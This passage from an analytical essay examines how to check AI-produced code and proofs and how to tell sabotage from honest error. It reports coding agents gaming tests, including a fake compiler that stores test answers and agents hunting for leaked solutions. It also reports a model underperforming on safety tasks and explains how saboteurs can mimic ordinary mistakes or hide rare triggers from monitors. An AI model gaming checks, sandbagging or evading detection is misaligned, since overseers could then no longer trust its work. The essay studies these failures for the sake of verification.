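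The model may have written the function this way because careless handling of errors is common in the code it learned to predict.

Training a model to score well on tests could also produce the flaw. If the tests contain only genuine signatures, a function that also accepts invalid ones passes every test, while a function that rejects some genuine ones fails some tests. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever tendencies led the model to write the lenient version, even though nobody intended that.

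A flaw may also be deliberate, meant to give someone unauthorized access. The aim could be the model's own, or that of a malicious author whose work the model is predicting.

The same flawed function could result from an honest error, sabotage or training on tests, so reading it more carefully would not show which it was. A saboteur chooses a flaw because it does harm and is hard to notice, while no process selects an honest error for either reason. A flaw that comes from training on tests fits neither description, because the training favours code that passes the tests, whether or not it does harm.

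*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, gives another way to classify wrong programs that pass their tests. Some pass because the tests are too weak, and others because the agent exploited a leak, for example by finding the official solution online. This division depends on what the agent did, which people can sometimes see in a record of its work, rather than on its motive, which is harder to observe.

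### How much one flaw reveals

Suppose that 1% of a model's artefacts are sabotaged, and that a certain flaw appears in 20% of those and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 artefacts, 100 are sabotaged and 20 of these have the flaw. Of the 9,900 honest ones, 495 have it. If an engineer finds the flaw in an artefact, the probability that it was sabotaged is therefore 20 in 515, or about 4%.

The general rule is

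odds of sabotage after finding the flaw = odds before × *s*/*h*,

where *s* is the share of sabotaged artefacts with the flaw and *h* the share of honest ones. The ratio *s*/*h* is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 4, which raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 4 to 99. If half of all artefacts were sabotaged, the same flaw would raise the chance to 80%, so the answer depends heavily on a starting figure that nobody knows for today's models.

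A saboteur who knows which mistakes are common can copy them. If a flaw appears in 6% of sabotaged artefacts and 5% of honest ones, finding it raises the chance of sabotage only from 1% to about 1.2%. If the flaw were equally common in both, finding it would not change the chance of sabotage at all.

Copying common mistakes limits the saboteur, though, because reviewers already look for them and many do little damage. The saboteur needs a mistake that looks ordinary, gets past the check and still does the intended harm. A small or simple artefact may not allow one.

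Some evidence has a much higher ratio. Suppose that half of all sabotaged programs contain an encrypted block of instructions that the program secretly unpacks and runs, compared with one in 100,000 honest ones. The ratio is 50,000, and finding such a block raises the chance of sabotage from 1% to 99.8%. People can therefore sometimes be confident that a flaw is sabotage, though they can rarely rule sabotage out when a flaw looks ordinary.

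### Cases from mathematics and software

In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood found an error and published a map on which the method fails. The proof works by swapping two colours along a chain of regions, and in one case it makes two such swaps at once. Either swap is safe alone, but making both can give two neighbouring regions the same colour. Kempe acknowledged the mistake but could not repair it. Heawood showed that the method still proves that five colours are enough.

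Nobody suspects Kempe of fraud, yet expert readers missed the error in his proof for years. A long delay before an error is found is therefore poor evidence of sabotage.

Apple's "goto fail" bug is harder to judge. On February 21, 2014, Apple released a security update for the iPhone, and programmers reading the published source code soon found what it fixed. Someone had repeated the line "goto fail" in the code that checks whether a website is genuine. The second copy always ran, so the program skipped the last step of the check and reported success. Anyone on the same network could have impersonated a secure site. The bug had been in iPhones since September 2012, and Apple did not say in its announcement who had found it.

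A slip with copy and paste, or a badly merged file, could produce a repeated line, but a careful saboteur might also choose one. Some commentators noticed that, according to leaked documents, Apple was added to a US surveillance programme in October 2012, a month after the bug first shipped. No evidence has emerged that anyone inserted the bug on purpose, and most programmers treat it as an accident. But an honest mistake and sabotage are about equally likely to produce the repeated line, so this judgement rests almost entirely on how rare people think this kind of sabotage is.

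The backdoor in XZ Utils was undoubtedly deliberate. XZ Utils is free compression software included in most versions of Linux. A contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements in 2021 and gradually gained control over its releases. The releases from February and March 2024 contained a backdoor that let anyone with a secret key run commands on certain computers through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely. The backdoor's code was hidden in files presented as samples for testing compression.

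Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor while measuring the speed of a database. He noticed that SSH logins were using too much processor time and taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ Utils, and published a warning on March 29, 2024. By then the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems but few of the stable ones that most servers run.

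After the warning, the project's original maintainer reviewed the contributor's other changes. One had added a stray full stop to a file that controls how the software is built, which made some builds silently leave out a protection that limits what the program can do. The maintainer called this sabotage because of who had typed it, though it would have looked like a typing error from anyone else.

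The sabotage lasted about five weeks, far less time than either of the other flaws. That doesn't mean sabotage is easier to find, since other cases may remain undiscovered and Freund found this one by chance.

The Underhanded C Contest, which Scott Craver of Binghamton University ran in several years between 2005 and 2015, tested whether programmers could make sabotage look like a slip. Judges favoured entries whose flaws would still look like innocent mistakes once found. In 2015, entrants wrote software that inspected nuclear warheads but would sometimes accept a fake. In the winning program, one file used four bytes for a number and another used eight, a mismatch that happens by accident in real projects.

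The contest shows that people can push the likelihood ratio close to 1 even in short programs, where a reader has time to study every line. Entrants explained their tricks to the judges, so we can't tell from the results how often a reviewer would have found them.

### Flaws that models imitate

In 2021, OpenAI researchers tested whether Codex, an early model trained to predict code, would copy the quality of the code in its prompt. Codex wrote worse programs when the examples in the prompt contained subtle bugs than when they were correct. Telling it to write correct code didn't close the gap, which grew with the size of the model. This is because a better predictor is more able to detect signs of carelessness in the prompt and continue the code in the same way.

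Later work found the same tendency without deliberately buggy examples. In 2023, Kevin Jesse and colleagues gave Codex code from real projects, cut off just before a line where a programmer had made a simple mistake. Codex was up to twice as likely to reproduce the original mistake, word for word, as the later correction. The same year, Tuan Dinh and colleagues found that a single potential bug in an unfinished program could cut another model's success rate by more than half.

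These models learned mainly by prediction. Today's coding models are also rewarded for passing tests, which discourages them from imitating mistakes that a test would catch. The results still matter for mistakes that the tests miss. They also show that a model can write flawed code without any aim of its own, even when it is able to write the code correctly.

### Flaws that come from passing the test

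In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 pieces of software, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features but not a second set that tested those features in combination. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so software that met the specification would have passed both sets.

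On one task, the agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. It used an existing compiler to get the right results for the visible tests, then stored them in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and returned the stored result. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected for the visible score, so it discarded the real compiler.

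On a database task, an agent's software passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The software could join two tables and sort rows into groups, but it could not group rows by a column that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate. The agent had built each feature separately, and the visible tests didn't require the features to work together.

Both programs score far better on the visible tests than on the hidden ones, and the scores alone don't show why. The code does, because a compiler full of stored answers can't be an honest mistake. When Zhao and colleagues sorted the failures by type, deliberate exploits were rare and failures to connect the parts were much more common, so someone who treated every large gap as cheating would usually be wrong.

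*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) also found that reading a program revealed more than testing it again. Agents were given programming problems in a setting where cheating was easy, and OpenAI's Codex (by then a coding agent) and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated openly. An AI judge that read the solutions was very good at spotting clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

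A model can cheat without intending harm. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every model tested on hard programming tasks tried to find the official answer instead of solving the problem. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks. Gui attributes them to a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answers had leaked. This explanation fits the pattern better than malice, since a saboteur would have no reason to limit itself to tasks it couldn't do.

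### The withdrawn mathematics papers

On October 7, 2026, a day after releasing its 722 mathematics papers, OpenAI announced it was withdrawing the three with the sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one paper, and the other two depended on a construction from that paper.

Mathematicians often make sign errors, so we can infer almost nothing about intent from this one. The circumstances also suggest an accident. A false result in pure mathematics harms hardly anyone, and a saboteur trying to discredit the work or mislead its readers could have chosen an error that lasted longer than a day. OpenAI withdrew the papers, as a human author would have done, and nobody had to decide what the model had intended.

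The sign error in these papers helped the argument reach its conclusion, as errors in finished proofs usually do. An author who gets stuck because a mistake breaks the argument will look for it, but one that seems to complete the argument can end up in the paper. This selection would produce a pattern of convenient errors even in honest work, though a reader who finds only such errors may suspect sabotage.

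### Looking for sabotage directly

The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether models sabotage work without being told to. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, placed four models from 2025 in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company. Some of the work would have changed the models' own behaviour or helped replace them, which might have given them a reason to do it badly. Two of the models often refused such work openly, but Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some cases, but all those that people reviewed were false alarms.

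This is some evidence that sabotage was rare in those models, but it is weaker than a simple count suggests because the models sometimes mentioned that they might be in a test. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed a model that sabotages work only when it is very confident it won't be caught, or that waits for some other trigger.

People also cannot count on recognising sabotage, even when it is common. In Shenoy, Zang and colleagues' *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors knew that about half the research projects were sabotaged, yet they did little better than chance at telling which.

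### Random faults and placed faults

Even if a checker can never learn the source of a particular flaw, the possible sources affect how much a test is worth. Suppose a fault shows up on a share *q* of inputs. If a tester picks *n* inputs independently and at random, the chance that all of them miss the fault is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of escaping 3,000 tests, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of escaping 10,000 tests. The tester doesn't need to know how the program works.

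The formula also holds for a saboteur's faults, as long as the saboteur can't predict the tests. A saboteur who knows a fixed set of tests can put the fault on inputs outside that set, and repeating the tests won't reveal it. Choosing fresh inputs at random solves that problem, but the saboteur can still make *q* extremely small. For example, a backdoor might open only when the program receives one particular 128-bit number, which random tests would have practically no chance of hitting.

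An honest error that appeared on only one input in 2¹²⁸ would hardly matter, because no user would ever encounter it. A backdoor that rare matters because somebody knows which input triggers it. Random tests put an upper limit on how often a fault will appear in ordinary use. That frequency is a fair guide to the harm from many honest errors, but not from a fault that an attacker can trigger at will.

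An honest error can also pass ordinary tests and leave a program open to attack. The goto fail bug never affected connections to genuine websites, so testing with ordinary traffic could not have revealed it. An attacker who discovered it could have used it as easily as a backdoor, but would have had to find it first, whereas a saboteur already knows where the flaw is. A single test with a forged signature would have exposed the bug, and a saboteur who expected that test would have chosen a different flaw.

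If training has removed the faults that a fixed set of tests can detect, the remaining faults, like those a saboteur places, are mostly ones the tests miss. The database in SpecBench passed every visible test, but that was no reason to expect it to do nearly as well on other inputs. Fresh tests work better against this kind of flaw than against sabotage, because nothing has selected the remaining faults to be rare.

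### Whether motive matters

One view is that a checker doesn't need to know the motive, only to limit the harm that accepted artefacts can do, because a flawed bridge falls down whatever its designer intended. This view is clearly right when the check covers the whole requirement, as it does for a solution to a logic puzzle. It is also why de Moura can invite people to distrust him and rely on Lean's kernel, although the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture showed that an attacker may then look for flaws in the kernel.

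When the check is partial, limiting the harm requires estimating how many bad artefacts get through and how much damage they do. Both depend on whether the flaws are honest errors or sabotage, so a user who ignores motive has in effect assumed honest error. The user could instead assume the worst about every artefact, which is safe but could mean rejecting most of them.

On the opposing view, the motive determines what to do next. An error calls for a patch, but sabotage calls for withdrawing the model, because patching one flaw leaves the model able to add others. Proven sabotage also casts doubt on everything else from the same source. That is why the xz contributor's stray full stop came to look sinister, whereas one honest bug would have been no reason to re-examine years of someone's work. Carlsmith adds that missed sabotage will generally do more harm than other missed failures, because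 its maker chose it specifically to undermine people's efforts.

Carlsmith nevertheless accepts part of the first view. He thinks people could get useful safety research even from AIs that are working against them, if they can check thoroughly that the work is good and free of sabotage, and can stop the AIs from doing harm in other ways. He says the idea should scare people and treats it as a temporary measure at best. It suits experimental work better than philosophical arguments, which are much harder to check.

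Some flaws come from training on tests, and the choice between patching and withdrawing doesn't cover them. A model that stores test answers in a program may not intend any harm, but correcting that program won't stop it from doing the same in the next. Its developers need to change the training or the tests, and this doesn't always work. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests fell from 35 percentage points to 9 on the database task, but grew by 25 points on the compiler task.

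When deciding what to do, it is therefore more useful to ask how the source of a flaw will respond to a correction. A mistake the model copied from its training text stays roughly where it was, so a new test that catches it will keep catching it. Further training can move flaws to whatever the new test misses, and a saboteur who learns of the test can avoid it immediately.

Users also don't have to be sure of sabotage before they withdraw a model. If keeping a saboteur would cause a loss *K* and withdrawing an honest model would cause a loss *W*, withdrawal is better when *pK* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*, where *p* is the chance that the model is a saboteur. At *p* = 4%, *K* must be more than 24 times *W*. A company using the model to write advertisements would probably keep it, but one using it to design the controls of a nuclear reactor might not.

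### Whether many artefacts can settle it

A large number of flaws might reveal more than a single one. Suppose again that a certain flaw appears in 5% of honest artefacts and 20% of sabotaged ones. In 100 artefacts, a model that sabotages everything would produce about 20 with the flaw, and an honest model about 5. A count of exactly 20 is over a million times as likely from the sabotaging model, so even a user who had thought sabotage very improbable should take it seriously.

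A model that sabotages only one artefact in 100 is much harder to detect. It raises the overall rate of the flaw from 5% to 5.15%, and an investigator would need well over 100,000 artefacts to have a good chance of noticing the difference, even if they knew the honest rate exactly. In practice, the honest rate changes by far more than 0.15 percentage points whenever the tasks get harder or the developer updates the model. If a saboteur matched both the kind and the rate of honest mistakes, there would be no difference to find.

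The counts can also mislead if one mistake affects many artefacts. OpenAI's three withdrawn papers reflect one error, and counting it three times would overstate how often the model goes wrong.

Another approach is to examine whom the errors favour. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt a particular company, the chance that 20 in a row would help it is about one in a million. Sabotage could explain such a run, but so could training on the company's own documents, or a checker that reports only the errors that hurt the company.

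Comparing matched tasks is more promising. The investigator gives a model pairs of equally difficult tasks that differ only in something that should matter to a saboteur, such as who will benefit from the work. Honest errors should be about equally common in both halves of a pair. The investigator doesn't need to know the normal error rate in advance, since the two halves are compared with each other.

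Shenoy and colleagues report that in a 2026 comparison by OpenAI, its model GPT-6 Astra completed fewer coding tasks when the instructions presented them as safety research than when they gave otherwise matched tasks a different purpose. Much of the gap remained after OpenAI excluded open refusals and cases in which the model had said it intended to withhold help. Random error would not produce a consistent difference like this. It might come from caution learned in training, if the model had come to treat safety research as sensitive, or from a difference in difficulty that the matching missed.

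A result like OpenAI's gives users good reason to distrust a model's work on one kind of task, whatever the cause. It can't show which failures were deliberate, because an individual failure on a safety task may look just like one on any other task. A model that sabotaged work only after a rare trigger would also behave identically on both halves of every pair until the trigger appeared.

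## Whether stating the requirement is easier than meeting it

A machine-checked proof rules out a flaw, accidental or deliberate, only if the stated requirement excludes it. Someone therefore has to write the requirement precisely, and Wentworth doubts that this saves much work. In the discussion of his post on verification, he imagined a contractor sending him a large piece of C code. Formal tools are supposed to show that such code does what the client wants and has no security holes. In practice, Wentworth wrote, expressing what he wants in the tools' language takes at least as much work as writing the code, and often he doesn't understand what he wants well enough to express it. He also expected a good security engineer to distrust the tools' assumptions.

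Defenders of formal methods answer that an expert can read a statement, and that it is usually far shorter than its proof. *A beginner's guide on how to autoformalize mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, 2026) tells mathematicians that learning to read Lean takes much less time than writing proofs in it. An AI can now write the proofs, so the mathematician's job is to check that the theorem is the intended one.

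Whether a requirement is easier to state than to meet depends on what is being built. The requirement for a 64-bit adder fits on one line, while the circuit has hundreds of gates. But a payroll program consists largely of rules about overtime, tax and holidays, so writing those rules precisely more or less amounts to writing the program.

### A sorting program that returns nothing

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts numbers, and requires only that the output be in order. If the output is *b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ, this means

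*b*ᵢ ≤ *b*ᵢ₊₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n* − 1.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. A proof assistant would correctly accept a proof that the program meets the requirement.

The obvious additions to the requirement still allow wrong outputs. If the output must also be as long as the input, the program can return a row of zeros. If it must also contain the same values as the input, the program can still turn 2, 1, 2 into 1, 1, 2. The user has to require that each value occur exactly as often in the output as in the input. Together with the condition on order, this allows only one output for each input.

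The finished requirement takes about two lines and the simplest sorting programs take five or six, so Wentworth's estimate is not far off for those programs. But the same two lines also cover a library routine that runs to hundreds of lines because programmers have tuned it for speed, and someone might want a model's help with that kind of program. The requirement still sets no limit on running time. A program that tries every possible order until it finds the right one would meet it, even though 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

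### Short statements and long definitions

On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem. After a heading, the Lean code reads, in ordinary notation:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It compiles anyway, because Lean checks only that a statement is well formed. Requiring *a*, *b* and *c* to be greater than 0 fixes it. Buzzard thinks any mathematician who knows Lean could spot this mistake by reading the code.

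People can learn fairly quickly to check whether Lean code states a theorem correctly. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) says he was probably the worst student in his Lean course. Still, after about 10 hours of class time, he could check with confidence that AI-written Lean code correctly stated the theorems in his research papers. Liehr and colleagues used a game to teach mathematicians in their field. An AI model wrote a theorem in Lean twice, once correctly and once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

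This is encouraging, but an author checking their own paper already knows exactly what the theorem should be, and players of the game know that one version is wrong. Someone who receives an unfamiliar theorem from a model has neither advantage, and can feel confident while still missing errors.

Formal statements also stay short only if somebody has already defined their terms. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis could rely on a definition that experts had vetted in Mathlib. Mathlib doesn't yet have everything needed to state the Hodge conjecture, an open problem about which shapes inside a geometric space can come from polynomial equations. Xena reports that a proposed Lean statement of the conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. A mathematician who wants to know whether the statement is right has to read many of those lines or trust whoever wrote them.

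The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. The theorem is a complete list of these groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. The list consists of several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. Axiom, an AI company, announced a formal proof in 2026. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-generated library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions the statement depends on. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

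Both sides can use these figures. A reader can skip about 98% of the imported code, as the defenders would expect. But at 100 lines an hour, an expert would need about 56 hours to read the rest and find out what Axiom had proved. Much of this work would not have to be repeated, because later theorems can use the definitions after experts have vetted them and added them to a library. Wentworth's complaint is therefore most serious for the first result in a new area, which is also where people are most likely to want a model's help.

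The Lean code that comes with a paper may not state the paper's main theorem, and readers who assume it does may not get as far as checking the definitions. Buzzard found that the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, or about 13%. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had said only that the code went with the papers, not that it proved their main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published before some of the formal work was complete.

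### When a proof is evidence that the statement is right

Buzzard remarks that Axiom's proof is by far the strongest evidence that its statement of the theorem is correct. This inference is reasonable, though it sounds circular. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem as stated would then be false, so it could have no valid proof. Similarly, nobody could have proved the misstatement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the failure would have led someone to re-examine it.

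A proof is much weaker evidence against mistakes that make a statement too easy to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives the example of someone who means to write that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but writes that if *p* is prime and *p* = 4, then *p* is odd. Lean accepts a one-line proof because no prime equals 4, so there are no cases to prove. The sorting requirement that allowed an empty list was also too easy to meet. The classification theorem would have the same problem if it required only that every finite simple group be on the list, and a definition let groups onto the list that don't belong there.

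A proof is also weaker evidence that a formal statement is right when the intended theorem is hard to prove. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes 100 formal versions of a true theorem, of which 80 are correct, 10 are false because they are too strong, and 10 are trivial because they are too weak. The model can prove all the trivial versions and none of the false ones. If it can also prove 90% of the correct versions, 72 of the 82 statements it proves are correct, so a proof cuts the chance of a bad statement from 20% to 12%. If the theorem is so hard that the model can prove only 5% of the correct versions, 4 of the 14 statements it proves are correct, and the chance that a proved statement is bad is 71%.

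The inference is therefore weakest for the results people most want. It weakens further if the model writes both the statement and the proof and can change the statement when a proof attempt fails. Nobody has proved the Hodge conjecture, so the 10,000 lines that its statement depends on don't have even this support.

Users can test for statements that are too easy. They can ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions, which would have exposed the theorem about *p* = 4. For a program, they can check whether the requirement rejects outputs they know to be wrong, such as an empty list or a row of zeros. Users should also be suspicious of a proof far shorter than experts expected.

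Lean's treatment of undefined expressions is another source of statements that are too easy. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Lean sets *x*/0 and log 0 to 0. In the lecture's example, √*x* = exp(½ log *x*) is correct for positive *x*, but at *x* = 0 Lean evaluates the right-hand side to 1, not 0. The same convention could matter for a safety requirement. If an engineer requires that the load on a beam divided by its strength be at most 1, a beam with a strength of 0 passes.

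### A loophole in a requirement written by an expert

Careful experts also write requirements that turn out not to be what people wanted. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth flows can "blow up" under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A flow blows up if the equations make the fluid's speed infinite at some point. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that smooth flows can blow up.

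The equations have an optional term for an outside force, such as gravity. Option C of Charles Fefferman's official problem statement from 2000 allows such a force, and OpenAI's solution uses one. Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts think of the problem as one about fluids without a force. The force in OpenAI's proof is highly contrived and unlike anything in nature. Within two weeks, three mathematicians had proved that the blowup disappears without it, so this method can't settle the case that most experts care about. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the Clay problem was settled but "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not".

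OpenAI met the requirement as written, so no check against that requirement could have revealed the difference. Fefferman's statement was precise, and specialists had been reading it for 26 years. Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had been working on blowup with a force for several years, and Córdoba defended the choice on the grounds that every known fluid is under some kind of force. But experts had little reason to worry about the wording until someone was close to meeting the requirement. Engineers who ask a model for an optimal design could face the same problem, because a wide search is likely to find any easy way of meeting the requirement that its author did not intend.

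### Whether the Lean proof matches the written one

OpenAI released a 166-page written proof and a Lean proof at the same time, which *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) singled out as a neglected part of the news. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argued that the check gives no such support to the written proof. They don't dispute the theorem or claim that the written proof is wrong.

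People use "translation into Lean" to mean two different tasks. In proof-finding, the theorem already has a correct formal statement, and an AI uses the written proof as a guide to find any proof that Lean accepts. In faithful translation, the AI has to preserve the meaning of every definition, lemma and argument in the text. Success at proof-finding establishes the theorem but doesn't show that the written argument works, since the AI may have repaired or replaced it.

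Bastounis and colleagues demonstrated this on the polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factorised it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked the model to write that argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). This would satisfy someone who only wanted the theorem, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether the original proof was sound.

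They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes proofs. In Lemma 8.6, the written proof bounds *m* derivatives of one function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5, so it is weaker because it assumes more. Elsewhere, the written proof bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference between two velocities. The Lean version also uses how sharply that difference varies from place to place, and it proves its bound by a different argument.

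Neither difference points to a mistake in the written proof. The step with four derivatives, for example, seems sound. It requires a sum over the points of a two-dimensional grid to be finite. The terms at distance *r* from the centre are about 1/*r*³, and the number of such points grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/*r*², which is finite. The Lean proof took a less efficient route that was enough for the final theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound elsewhere can't cite the Lean code as a check of it.

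There appears to be no published reply to the paper. Its main point is hard to deny, and its practical importance depends on what people want from the written proof. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the manuscript very hard to read. Anyone who wants to learn from the manuscript still needs to know whether its arguments hold. Software users could face the same problem if a model supplies a verified program with an explanation of how it works. The proof covers only the program, so an engineer who relies on the explanation when later changing the program may break it.

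Translating the Lean proof back into English would not settle the matter, because someone would then have to check that translation too.

### What the undecidability result shows

Bastounis and colleagues also proved a limit on faithful translation. They imagine a textbook author who writes a polynomial equation containing a number *n* and at least nine unknowns. The author then defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and notes that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1.

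The remark is trivial if *N* exists. But if the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no such *N*, and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark. Bastounis and colleagues show that no program can tell, for every equation of this kind, whether *N* exists, even if the program could find out whether any given program halts. They can make the question harder without limit by using more complicated definitions.

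Lean would not catch the problem. In a simpler example, the equation *x*₁ + *x*₂ − *n* = 0 always has the solution *x*₁ = *n*, *x*₂ = 0, so *N* doesn't exist. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. Lean therefore takes *N* to be 0 and *r* to be 1, and accepts the remark, which then reduces to 4 = 4.

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives a correct answer, whatever the text. It allows one that sometimes returns "I can't tell", and users could then ask the text's author to prove that *N* exists, as mathematicians normally do when they define something this way. Like Turing's halting theorem, it applies to arbitrary inputs, and people can reject the awkward ones. The theorem also has little to do with the Navier–Stokes differences, which arose because the AI only had to find a proof that Lean would accept.

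A failed project at Meta is better evidence that faithful translation is hard in practice. In the spring of 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the results. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had a formal version, but the user who looked at that book could not find a single one without a fatal error. Another user found that the theorems proved from an algebraic geometry book were exactly those already in Mathlib. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness mainly by using other AIs. The Lean users found the errors quickly, so in this case experts could judge the statements.

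### Requirements that nobody knows how to write

Unlike the textbooks, some requirements come with no precise statement to translate. Wentworth's example is choosing the best refrigerator for himself by his own long-term values. He has no idea how to write this as a test a computer could run. Even if an AI gave him a formal proof that one refrigerator was best, he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

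One reader replied that this has little to do with how hard problems are to compute, because if Wentworth could write a formula that scored any refrigerator, a computer could score them all and pick the best. The correction is fair and also supports Wentworth's view of the work involved, since nearly all the difficulty here is in stating the requirement.

"Safe to release" is a requirement of this kind with much higher stakes. A company that wants to release an AI model to the public could require that it refuse 1,000 specific dangerous requests, but it might answer the next one. Requiring that nobody ever come to harm through the model would rule out almost any widely used product. The company could require that the benefits outweigh the harms, but to check this it would have to predict what millions of people will do with the model's answers, and agree on how to weigh one person's loss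 against another's gain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues' proposal for guaranteed safe AI faces this difficulty because it needs a formal specification of acceptable outcomes.

Sometimes people can replace such a requirement with a narrower one that they know how to write. For example, they could require that a file-compression program never connect to a network or write outside one folder. This limits the damage the program can do directly, though it doesn't define safety. This approach is less useful for designs and advice, which are valuable because people act on them, as the users of Wentworth's fusion generator did.

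Users could also ask a model to write the requirement. The draft might well include conditions they had missed, such as the rule about repeated values in the sorting example. They would then have to decide whether the draft captures what they want, without a formal statement to check it against.

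## How the cost of checking grows with size and novelty

Users who know exactly what they want still have to check whether they got it, and this takes far more work for some artefacts than for others. A large artefact takes a long time to read, and its many parts can interfere with one another. Users have nothing reliable to compare a new kind of artefact with, and it may have faults that only show once somebody builds it.

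### Length and interactions

Reading time grows roughly in proportion to length, but the number of interactions between parts can grow much faster. A set of *n* parts contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and two parts that work on their own may fail together, as joining and grouping did in the SpecBench database.

| Parts | Possible pairs | Pairs if each part connects to four others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 |
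| 100 | 4,950 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2,000 |

Engineers limit the interactions between parts by letting each part connect to only a few others. But parts can affect each other without any planned connection. Two programs may compete for the same memory, and one block of a chip may overheat the next. Someone who checks only the connections in the design will miss these problems.

A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible combinations, but six well-chosen tests can cover all four on/off combinations for each of the 45 pairs of settings. In 2004, Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology studied real software failures and found that most needed only one or two conditions to occur together, and none needed more than six. This is encouraging for finding accidental errors, but a saboteur can choose a trigger that depends on all ten settings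 at once.

### Reading a program or running its tests

The new version of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, has about 780,000 lines of code (Sumner, 2026, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*). At 300 lines an hour, a common pace for careful review, one reviewer would need 2,600 hours to read it, or 65 weeks of 40 hours. By the end, other people would have changed much of the code the reviewer read in the first week.

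Bun also has a test suite, which on Linux consists of 60,624 tests that make about 1.39 million checks. Bun's developers split these tests into 60 parts, so if running them all took 20 hours of computing, running the parts in parallel would take about 20 minutes. Rerunning everything after each fix takes almost no human time, while a reader has to work out what else the fix affects.

This comparison leaves out the time spent writing the tests. If each one took 15 minutes, the suite took about 15,000 hours, nearly six times as long as one reading of the program. The tests saved so much time only because Bun's developers had already written them for an older version. Someone who asks a model for a new program has no such suite. The model could write one in a few hours, but then somebody has to check that the tests expect the right results.

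### Rewrites with an original to copy

Until May 2026, Bun's tests checked a version written in a programming language called Zig. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, had Claude translate that version's 535,496 lines into Rust. This took 11 days, and he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The tests were written in a third language, so they could run on either version.

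Sumner also had at least two other copies of Claude check every change for bugs, without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. He read much of the old and new code side by side and confirmed that the tests were running. He had good reason to be careful, because Claude had at one point got code to compile by replacing functions with empty stand-ins.

The new version passed the whole test suite on all six platforms before Sumner adopted it. People have since found 19 faults that the rewrite introduced, all now fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the program performed an action inside a check that Zig always runs but Rust leaves out of the version users receive, so the feature worked in the developers' test builds but broke for some users.

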